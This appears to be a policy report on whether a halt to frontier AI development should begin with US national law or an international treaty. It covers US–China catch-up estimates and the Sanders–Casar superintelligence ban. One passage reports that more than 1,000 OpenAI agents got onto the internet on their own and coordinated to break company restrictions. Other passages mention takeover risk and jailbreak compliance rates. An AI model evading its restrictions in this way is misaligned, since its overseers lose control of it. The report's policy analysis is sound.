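# Who halts first: national law or international treaty in plans to stop frontier AI development

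## The choice of who halts first

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to halt the development of more capable systems, temporarily or indefinitely, and several groups have published plans for doing so. Most of these plans end with an international agreement that binds both the United States and China, the two countries whose companies lead the field. Some start with a law in one country, while others delay serious restrictions until at least two governments have agreed to them.

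The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has put forward both orders, international first and domestic first, within about a month. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In that scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August, a week after an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort. It said that in reality it "may be good to start with domestic regulation" and then widen it into international coordination. The group still prefers a joint regime with China and wants any domestic regime to become international as early as possible. It acknowledged that it had thought the new proposals through less carefully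 than the scenario.

### What a halt would stop, and why

Companies train a frontier model by running enormous amounts of computation on specialised chips until the model performs well. They then run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Plans for a halt would mostly let inference continue. When Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

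Large training runs are the most visible target of a halt. Research that raises capability matters too, because a better algorithm gets a stronger model out of the same chips. A third target is AI doing AI research, which Casar calls "AI building AI." Advocates fear that once models can do this research without people, progress will be too fast for anyone to check. If a rule covered only large training runs, a company could keep refining its methods and use the improvements as soon as the halt ended. AI Futures Project concedes that even if every chip had to serve outside customers, companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

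Pacing is a milder measure than a halt. It uses rules to slow the arrival of more capable AI without necessarily stopping it, and it raises the same problem of who goes first.

The case for a halt usually rests on the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI that is substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, drafted a treaty to prevent it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds ASI with present methods. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a longer list of worries in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, including mass unemployment, a third world war and AI that nobody can control.

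Legislators tend to cite more immediate events. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own in July 2026 and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own systems, but much weaker evidence for MIRI's claim, which concerns systems that nobody has built.

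Opponents reply that a halt would also harm people. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in the foundation's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026). He said it would keep better AI from helping patients, scientists and household budgets. This objection matters to the order of steps because the first country to halt would lose those benefits while others kept them.

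The reach of a law can depend on how it defines superintelligence. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When they formally introduced the bill later that month, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The earlier wording could plausibly have covered products already on sale. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity.

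### Why plans reach for compute

A regulator who wants to stop frontier AI development needs something to measure, and the usual choice is compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips. These are physical objects, the largest collections of them sit in conspicuous buildings, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Algorithms are harder to police because anyone with a copy can use one. The size of a training run can also be measured in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP, so a law or treaty can state its limit as a single number.

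MIRI's draft sets limits in FLOP, which inspectors would check by tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them. A fixed limit loosens as methods improve, because a training run below it yields a stronger model each year. The draft partly addresses this by prohibiting research that advances toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. The draft acknowledges that new development methods could still weaken the agreement.

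### The dilemma

If one country halts alone, its rivals keep training and pass the level at which it stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes this fear in the AI 2040 scenario, where the US government realises that it has lost control of the situation while analysts keep insisting that China will continue its research if America slows down alone. AI Futures Project guesses that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. It would take that long partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones, for instance by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and would have less to copy after an American halt.

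The worry about a unilateral American halt assumes that China is racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes this, with evidence that American accounts may misrepresent what China wants from AI. If so, halting alone is less risky than its critics suppose. But China's current priorities are weak evidence of what it would do if the United States stopped and China could take the lead.

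If the country waits for a treaty, companies will keep developing AI during the negotiations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. Talks that began in 2026 and took as long would end in 2035. The AI Futures Project's staff have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, and they want aggressive pacing to begin by roughly that point. START is only one case, its talks had gaps, and frightened governments might move faster. But even on the latest of those forecasts, negotiators would have to finish in less than half the time START took.

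The talks now under way between Washington and Beijing concern AI safety and oversight, not a halt. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in late September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The subjects are safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions, according to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though neither side put this in a written statement. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

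Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) are slightly more optimistic in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*. They think the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss.

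A national halt looks no closer. The Sanders–Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, Scripps News reported. Nobody is choosing between two available options today, but the order still matters because it determines what advocates draft, whom they try to persuade, and what they will have ready if a crisis changes minds in Washington or Beijing.

### National-first and treaty-first

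A plan is national-first if one country restricts its own developers before any international agreement exists. The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest example. A plan is treaty-first if serious restrictions begin only after two or more states agree to them.

Treaty-first plans come in two forms. AI 2040: Plan A and MIRI's draft both start with a deal between the United States and China, on the reasoning that no agreement can work while either stays out. Other plans start with a coalition of willing countries that binds itself without waiting for all the leading AI powers. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that would begin without either superpower and use trade restrictions and penalties to get both to join. A US–China deal needs the consent of the two governments with the most to give up, while a coalition can start without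 them but must then change the behaviour of countries richer and better armed than most of its members.

The two forms differ in whether the plan can start while one of the leading powers refuses. Authors' own labels are a poor guide to which form a plan takes. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the institute's agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a shared threat, but the plan still depends on Washington and Beijing.

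National law and treaty are also hard to separate. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that even the modest hotline for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing discussed in the autumn would need domestic law. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, he said, and only then could the two agree on when to notify each other. A treaty to halt development would need far more domestic legislation, so a treaty-first plan that includes none is probably incomplete.

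### Order of signature and order of restriction

Many plans mix the types. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the United States halt first, but would also make it official policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

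The middle-power proposal is mixed in the opposite way. Governments would sign early, but the agreement would take effect only when its signatories account for at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Until then, signing has few drawbacks for a country and does not provoke the superpowers, and each new signature shows other countries that they are not alone. However, a government that signs in the first year could remain unrestricted for a long time, or forever. A national law could use the same device. If a parliament passed a halt that takes effect only when a named rival passes one too, the law would work like a treaty-first plan.

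It therefore helps to keep two orders apart: who signs or legislates first, and whose developers first have to stop or slow down.

| Plan | First legal step | When restrictions start | Who must comply at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | US law | On enactment | Developers under US law |
| Data-centre moratorium bill | US law | On enactment | Builders of large US data centres |
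| AI 2040: Plan A | US–China agreement | After the agreement | Developers in both countries |
| Middle-power agreement | Treaty among willing states | At 20% of world GDP and 20% of population | Member states, with trade measures against non-members |

Only the order in which restrictions take effect bears directly on the dilemma. A signature that restricts nobody neither gives up a lead nor delays AI development.

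### Five questions for any plan

Anyone who drafts or judges a plan can get past the labels with five questions.

1. Who moves first? The answer should name the first party to sign and the first party to restrict, and the legal power that each would use. AI Futures Project believes that the US government could impose pacing on its own companies today, though some measures may need Congress. An international plan needs the consent of at least one more government.

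2. What applies meanwhile? An interim measure is a restriction or preparation that applies before the intended international agreement is in force. If a treaty-first plan has none, it accepts whatever companies manage to build during the negotiations.

3. What releases it? A release condition is what must be true before a government lifts or relaxes the halt. The Sanders–Casar pause on advanced development would last until a new federal department is running and has written safety rules, which could happen without any change abroad. MIRI's halt would last until development can go ahead without the dangers that prompted it. That is closer to the purpose of a halt, and much harder for two governments to agree that they have reached.

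4. What brings in the next party? Some plans rely on example. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American slowdown because it too wants AI development to go safely. The middle-power plan relies on pressure, since each new member makes it costlier for the remaining countries to stay outside. Hope of imitation is cheap to write into a plan, so a reader should look for the reason why the second country would move, and for what it would lose by staying out.

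5. What happens if nobody follows? The AI Futures Project would let the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That caps the loss from going first, though it also tells a rival that holding out will bring the halt to an end. The middle-power coalition would escalate instead, from export controls through sanctions to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases its members would claim a right of self-defence. Sanders and Casar give no fallback in their one-page summary, and their ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent whatever other countries did.

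## How long one country can halt alone

If one country halts alone, the catch-up time is how long a rival needs to reach its level. A national-first plan has to achieve its purpose within that time, whether that is safety research, better security or a deal with the rival. Published estimates of how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted run from about six months to about a year.

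### The published estimates

MIRI's November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. MIRI cites data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but does not show a calculation. It also considers it unclear how long it would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence, so the six-month estimate does not indicate how near the danger is.

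The longer figure, a year, comes from an August 2026 estimate by AI Futures Project. The group estimated that the United States leads China by only about four to eight months when both work at full speed. It estimated that China would take a year to catch up because it would move more slowly once American companies stopped producing new models and algorithms to copy or steal.

Six months is the middle of the group's range for the lead, so a year of catch-up implies that China would move at about half its usual speed. The ends of the range imply between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed. MIRI's figure is what a six-month lead would give if China did not slow down. So the two groups roughly agree about the lead but differ about how much a halt would slow China.

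### A worked example

The relation between lead and catch-up time is simple enough to write down. Count progress in months, where one month is the distance the leading country covers in a month at full speed. The lead is L months. The leader advances at speed s and the rival at speed r, with 1 as full speed and 0 as a complete halt. Each month the rival gains r − s, so the lead lasts

L / (r − s) months

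as long as r is greater than s. If the leader moves at least as fast as the rival, the rival never catches up.

The table uses a lead of six months and compares the result with talks that last 6, 12 or 36 months. All the numbers are illustrative assumptions. The report later covers how long real negotiations take.

| Leader's speed (s) | Rival's speed (r) | The lead lasts | 6 months of talks | 12 months of talks | 36 months of talks |
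|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | Just fit | Too long | Too long |
| 0 | 0.5 | 12 months | Fit | Just fit | Too long |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 24 months | Fit | Fit | Too long |

Three years of talks would outlast the lead in every row. A six-month lead would last that long only if the rival's pace exceeded the leader's by no more than one-sixth of full speed. If the United States halted completely, China would have to work at no more than one-sixth of its normal pace, and nobody has published an estimate anywhere near that low.

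The 24 months in the last row assume that the leader keeps developing at quarter speed. Over two years that adds six months' worth of progress, so the most capable models at the end are more dangerous than those at the start. A government that halts because it thinks the next model may be uncontrollable therefore cannot choose slow development. The row probably also overstates how long the lead would last, since the rival can copy from the new models the leader produces. If that raised the rival's speed from 0.5 to 0.625, the lead would last 16 months instead of 24.

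Real speeds would also change during the halt. If Chinese companies used their own models to automate more of their research, r would rise, and American companies could not respond by doing the same.

### Measuring the lead

Analysts estimate the lead from benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models, because nobody can observe it directly. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no model was significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average, or six when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the best model of the earlier date.

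This comparison is between two ways of releasing a model, but it indirectly compares China and the US, because Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data. Epoch has also compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, a result the forum user gmays shared in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*.

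The American lead over China looked much smaller after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In May, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

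How much smaller the gap is depends on the measure. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives heavy weight to coding and agent tasks. On a preliminary score for Epoch's broader index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Kimi K3 did particularly badly on hard mathematics, where it trailed an American model that was seven months old.

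These figures all measure how long ago American companies had what Chinese companies have now. How long the United States can halt alone depends on the forward gap, which is the time China needs to reach what the United States has now. The two gaps are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed. scaling01 estimated the forward gap by extending Chinese trends until they met the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. Moonshot's trend reached that score 8.6 months after the model's release, and the trend for Chinese models as a whole reached it after 11 months.

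A halt could give the United States less or more time than 8.6 or 11 months. The count starts in April, so if the United States had stopped at that level in mid-July, when Kimi K3 came out, more than three months would already have passed and about five to eight would have remained. The time could also be longer, because the trends describe Chinese progress while new American models kept coming out, and so leave out any slowdown that a halt would cause.

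Newer estimates are near the upper end of AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag in cyber capabilities, and a lag of about 7 months in a September test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of furniture assembly. Both estimates again compare open-weight with closed models. The cyber figure is at the low end of the range Amodei gave in May.

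Public tests probably understate the lead. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would extend Epoch's four months to nearly eight. Part of that difference may arise because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

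American companies also hold back their best models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or a version of it, about six weeks before its release. Comparisons of public models leave out that advantage, and a halt that covered internal models would stop development at a level outsiders had not yet seen.

Other problems do not bias the measured gap in a particular direction. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reports a gap of roughly three to seven months on Epoch's index since early 2025. But it objects that Epoch tests models in a simple standard set-up, whereas companies train them to work inside more elaborate coding tools. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run or how fast its researchers could train the next one, both of which matter a great deal if the race resumes after a halt.

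Four to eight months is a sensible planning range on this evidence. The later measures make six or seven months more likely than four, though none was designed to estimate how long one country can halt alone.

### How much a halt would slow the rival

The rival's speed is harder to estimate than the lead, and the difference between six months and a year depends on it. US agencies believe that copying is widespread. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024.

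Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of their competitors' compute stay close to them. It concludes that distillation might let them match broad capabilities with several times less compute, although the evidence is "patchy" and the saving is probably less than tenfold. It reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones. Copying published or leaked innovations helps less, because companies with more compute copy them too and a follower still needs time to train a new model. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

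Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* is much less favourable to AI Futures Project. It argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's performance, and credits Moonshot with scaling up known methods well. If that is right and other Chinese companies can do the same, China would keep most of its speed after an American halt.

With inference still allowed after a halt, Chinese companies could also continue to distil from every model already released, and they could use stolen algorithms that they have not yet put to use. They would lose the supply of newer American models, which matters mainly because a distilled model (the student) tends to perform worse than the model it learns from (the teacher). In Epoch's table, a student distilled from R1 with almost as many active parameters (the numbers a model uses at each step) scored 62.1% on a test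 of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5%. A follower can usually make up for this by switching to a better teacher. After a halt no better teacher would arrive, so closing the remaining gap to the American level would depend on Chinese research and compute.

So the slowdown would probably be small at first, greater as China approached the line, and greater still past it. Copying only helps a company catch up, as Epoch AI points out, and overtaking requires innovations of its own or more compute. China is weakest in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies partly get around the shortage by using smuggled chips and renting American chips in other countries' data centres. A halt could speed China up if American companies rented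 their idle chips to anyone who would pay.

AI Futures Project's assumption that China would move at half speed is plausible, but a plan should not depend on it. A cautious plan assumes that China does not slow down before it reaches the line, so a country halting alone has only its raw lead of four to eight months.

### The objection that China would win

At an event on 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, gave the main objection to halting alone: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The quotation appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Bessent also said that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter, and that America's large defence budget would not protect the country.

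In May, Anthropic made a fuller case for staying ahead. It argues that powerful AI would let an authoritarian government monitor and repress people without needing human enforcers, and that China's armed forces could put a new capability into use within weeks. If a Chinese company had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of a system that finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic also thinks a close race makes AI less safe because companies rush releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when tested with a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

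Anthropic competes with these companies and would profit from the restrictions it recommends, but its argument does not depend on its motives. A lone halt would lead to the close race Anthropic warns of. By the time China reached the line, the two countries would have equally capable models, and neither would have room for caution.

The harm to cyber defence would come sooner. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that "unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack." In October 2026, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A country that halted could still use its existing models for defence, but they would stop improving while attackers got better.

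A country with a six-month lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, even if its rival never slows down. AI Futures Project's fallback, speeding up again if China is about to dominate, therefore answers Bessent's claim that no pause is possible, but it does not make an indefinite halt workable.

The group also replies that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might obtain it almost immediately afterwards. A country that slowed down and spent the time on security could end up with a larger lead when it matters most. This is a strong reply to Anthropic's position, since a lead that China can steal gives democracies little protection. But the risk of theft also makes every estimate of catch-up time less reliable. If Chinese hackers stole the best American model on the first day of a halt, much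 of the lead would vanish that day. Without a serious security programme, a halt might not last even six months before China caught up.

Bessent's own account of China's progress weakens his objection. He told a congressional committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The more China relies on American models, the more an American halt would slow it down. Bessent can still argue that China would get there eventually, but if its progress is mostly stolen, he cannot easily argue that it would continue unchanged without new American models to copy.

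Even after catching up, China would also need much longer to pull far ahead. Suppose, again as an illustration, that superintelligence lies 24 months beyond the American frontier at full speed. If the United States stopped for good, a China that started six months behind would get there after 30 months at full speed or 60 at half speed. The halt would have delayed superintelligence by 6 months or by 36. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it, would think either delay worth having. Bessent, who fears Chinese control more than loss of control, would see China getting there first as a defeat. Much of the argument about lone halts is a disagreement over which of these dangers is worse, and better estimates of the American lead will not settle it.

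AI Futures Project illustrates the tradeoff between speed and safety with an example. It supposes a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed, and around 40% under a strict safety regime that still keeps the United States ahead of China. These figures are assumptions, and the group acknowledges great uncertainty about them. Someone who put the full-speed risk at 5% would see far less reason to use up the US lead by slowing down.

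The Center for American Progress observes that Bessent's objection assumes China will not cooperate, so Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation. But as of November 2026, the dialogue with Beijing included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A plan that begins with an American halt should therefore assume that China will keep developing frontier AI.

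### Whether a promise to resume weakens the halt

If the United States intends to speed up again before it loses its lead, it has to keep some of that lead in reserve and cannot use the whole catch-up time. With a reserve of M months, the halt can last (L − M) / (r − s) months. With a six-month lead and two months in reserve, a complete halt can last eight months if China moves at half speed, but only four if China does not slow down.

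Even a two-month reserve may be too little, because the rival keeps improving while the halting country trains its first new model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a training run might take. A rival at full speed would use up the reserve before such a run finished.

Someone also has to decide when the reserve is reached. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on one index and about five months behind on another. If the law ended the halt when Chinese dominance became "imminent", a company that wanted to resume would cite the first figure, and a supporter of the halt would cite the second. Legislators would do better to choose the measure and the threshold before the halt begins, when neither side knows whose case they will favour. They would also need access to unreleased American models and some estimate of what Chinese companies have not released.

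Another danger is that companies will stockpile for a restart. AI Futures Project calls compute that an agreement keeps out of capability work "dry tinder", and warns that it could fuel a very fast jump in capability once the agreement ends. The group worries about this less for domestic measures, which would not last as long. But a halt that ends because China is about to take the lead would end in a hurry, leaving little time to respond if companies turn out to have large stockpiles.

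A country that halts and then resumes also has less of its lead left for a second halt. If a halt in 2026 uses up four months of a six-month lead, two months remain for a later halt, when models may be far more dangerous. AI Futures Project mentions this drawback of acting early, but thinks better security could offset it by keeping China from obtaining later models. Its members disagree about whether aggressive measures today would help.

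The effect of an American promise to resume development depends on what China's leaders want. If they mainly want to get ahead, a credible promise removes much of the reward for racing, because the Americans would start again before they lost the lead. If they mainly fear AI that nobody can control, the promise gives them a reason to stop too, since continuing would restart American development. They have no such reason if they expect the Americans to resume whatever China does.

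The promise must therefore also commit the United States to stay halted if China verifiably halts. AI Futures Project suggests something similar for regulators, who would tolerate less risk if China adopted comparable rules and more if China accelerated. Writing both parts of the promise into law makes the halt shorter if China refuses to join, but gives China a better reason to join than an unconditional halt would. Under an unconditional halt, China could gain the lead by waiting.

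## Starting with a national ban

A legislature can ban work on superintelligence without the consent of any other government. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would do this for the United States. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, proposes that many countries pass such laws at once and set up international institutions afterwards.

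### What the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid

The bill has a permanent part and a temporary part. The permanent part bans building or deploying ASI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system counts as ASI if it either has superhuman performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The ban would therefore cover a system that is mediocre at most human work but could start a pandemic that would kill everyone.

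This ban would be hard to enforce on its own. Developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, and tests can show that it outperforms people in most domains only after it exists. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal department supervise the destruction of any ASI, but that may be too late if the system could disempower humanity. Preventing ASI therefore depends mostly on the pause and the rules for less capable systems.

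The temporary part immediately pauses work on advanced AI. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, but it lets developers continue their work with extra duties.

For a leading company, 10^25 operations is not a large training run. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. If a company has 10,000 of these chips and gets 40% of that speed in practice, it performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reaches 10^25 in about 29 days. The largest companies have many times as many chips, and newer ones, so the pause would stop their ordinary training runs as well as the record-breaking ones.

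Smaller experiments, including those on better training methods, would stay below the line. The bill also has rules about what a system can do, which might cover some of them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, meaning AI building AI.

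Stan describes the same provision more mildly, treating a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. A ban would stop AI from building AI whatever the size of the training run, while a warning sign would only show the department where to look. A literal ban on deception might also outlaw products that Casar has promised to leave alone, because chatbots can already write convincing lies. Whoever drafts such a list needs a test for each item and a score at which the ban begins.

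After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reports. The early plan matters because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. If the department reviewed models only when companies sought to release them, it could miss the ones most useful for building their successors.

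People who break or try to circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A government might well hesitate to dissolve one of the country's most valuable companies over a training run slightly above the limit, so the department would also need lesser powers for smaller breaches, such as issuing fines and shutting down a run.

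The new department would work with the State Department on the international agreements that the bill makes official policy. The bill also calls for coordination with allies. It requires the government to attempt both, but its domestic measures do not depend on the outcome.

### What ends the pause

The pause would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, and American officials control both conditions.

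The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, gives a rough idea of how long it could take to set up a new regulator and write its rules. President Obama signed the law creating the bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its main rule on mortgage lending in January 2013, two and a half years after the law was signed. The bureau had the advantage of taking over staff and powers from existing agencies.

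A 30-month pause would far outlast the American lead. If the lead is six months and American development stops completely, China would remain behind throughout the pause only if it worked at no more than a fifth of its normal pace. The department could move faster with interim rules, which US agencies can sometimes issue without the usual public consultation. But the sponsors want a pause to allow time to learn what safe development requires, and a department that writes its rules in a few weeks has little time to do so.

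The condition also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the government. A president who dislikes the pause could appoint sympathetic officials, have them adopt light rules and declare the department ready, while one who wants a longer pause could leave posts empty. The Senate could also keep posts empty by refusing to confirm nominees, as Republicans did with the consumer bureau, which had no confirmed director until July 2013. That delay weakened the regulator, but a similar delay under the Sanders–Casar bill would keep the pause in place for the whole industry.

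Sanders chose a different condition for ending the data-centre moratorium that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the bill's text, which keeps the moratorium in place until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it. A hostile administration could not end it by appointing officials, but a deadlocked Congress could leave it in force for years after it had served its purpose.

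| Measure | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on advanced AI | A fully staffed department with clear rules | President and department, with Senate confirmation of senior posts |
| Ban on ASI | Only repeal or amendment | Congress and the president |
| Data-centre moratorium | A later law that expressly ends it | Congress and the president |

Under any of these conditions, the Chinese government could not shorten or lengthen the American halt by changing its own behaviour. American negotiators could not promise to extend the pause in return for a Chinese one without going back to Congress. Sanders and Casar could fairly reply that they meant the pause to give the country a regulator, not to serve as a bargaining chip. A pause that ends when the regulator is ready also gives up less of the American lead than one that waits for Beijing.

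That reply works for the pause but not for the ban. After the pause, American companies could resume development under federal rules, but they would have to stop again, indefinitely, when they reached the legal definition of ASI. If China had no such limit, the United States would again face the problem of halting alone, this time with much more capable models on both sides. The bill gives diplomats the years between the two stops to get other countries to accept the same limit.

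A drafter who wanted the pause to help them could add a promise to keep it in place for as long as China verifiably halted too, even after the department was ready.

### The bill's chances

A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a Google DeepMind engineer endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some natural allies outside the industry were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

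Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they retook the House and Senate in the November 2026 elections. Winning both chambers would not be enough to make it law. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the Senate, they would normally need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Trump, who holds office until January 2029, could then veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Given how he uses the word, he probably meant AI in general, but that also suggests he would oppose the bill.

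The moratorium bill is no more encouraging. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and congress.wiki lists no progress since. A crisis could make Congress act much faster than this record suggests. Without a crisis, an American ban is unlikely before 2029, and anyone whose plan needs one sooner should explain what will change the votes.

### A Narrow Path

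ControlAI's plan gives more detail than the Sanders–Casar bill about what happens after the first laws pass. The first of its three phases, Phase 0 (Safety), is a list of measures for countries to adopt immediately. These would prohibit attempts to build superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can break out of the environment its developer runs it in. Developers would also have to show in advance that a system will stay within known limits. A licensing system would restrict how generally capable AI could become.

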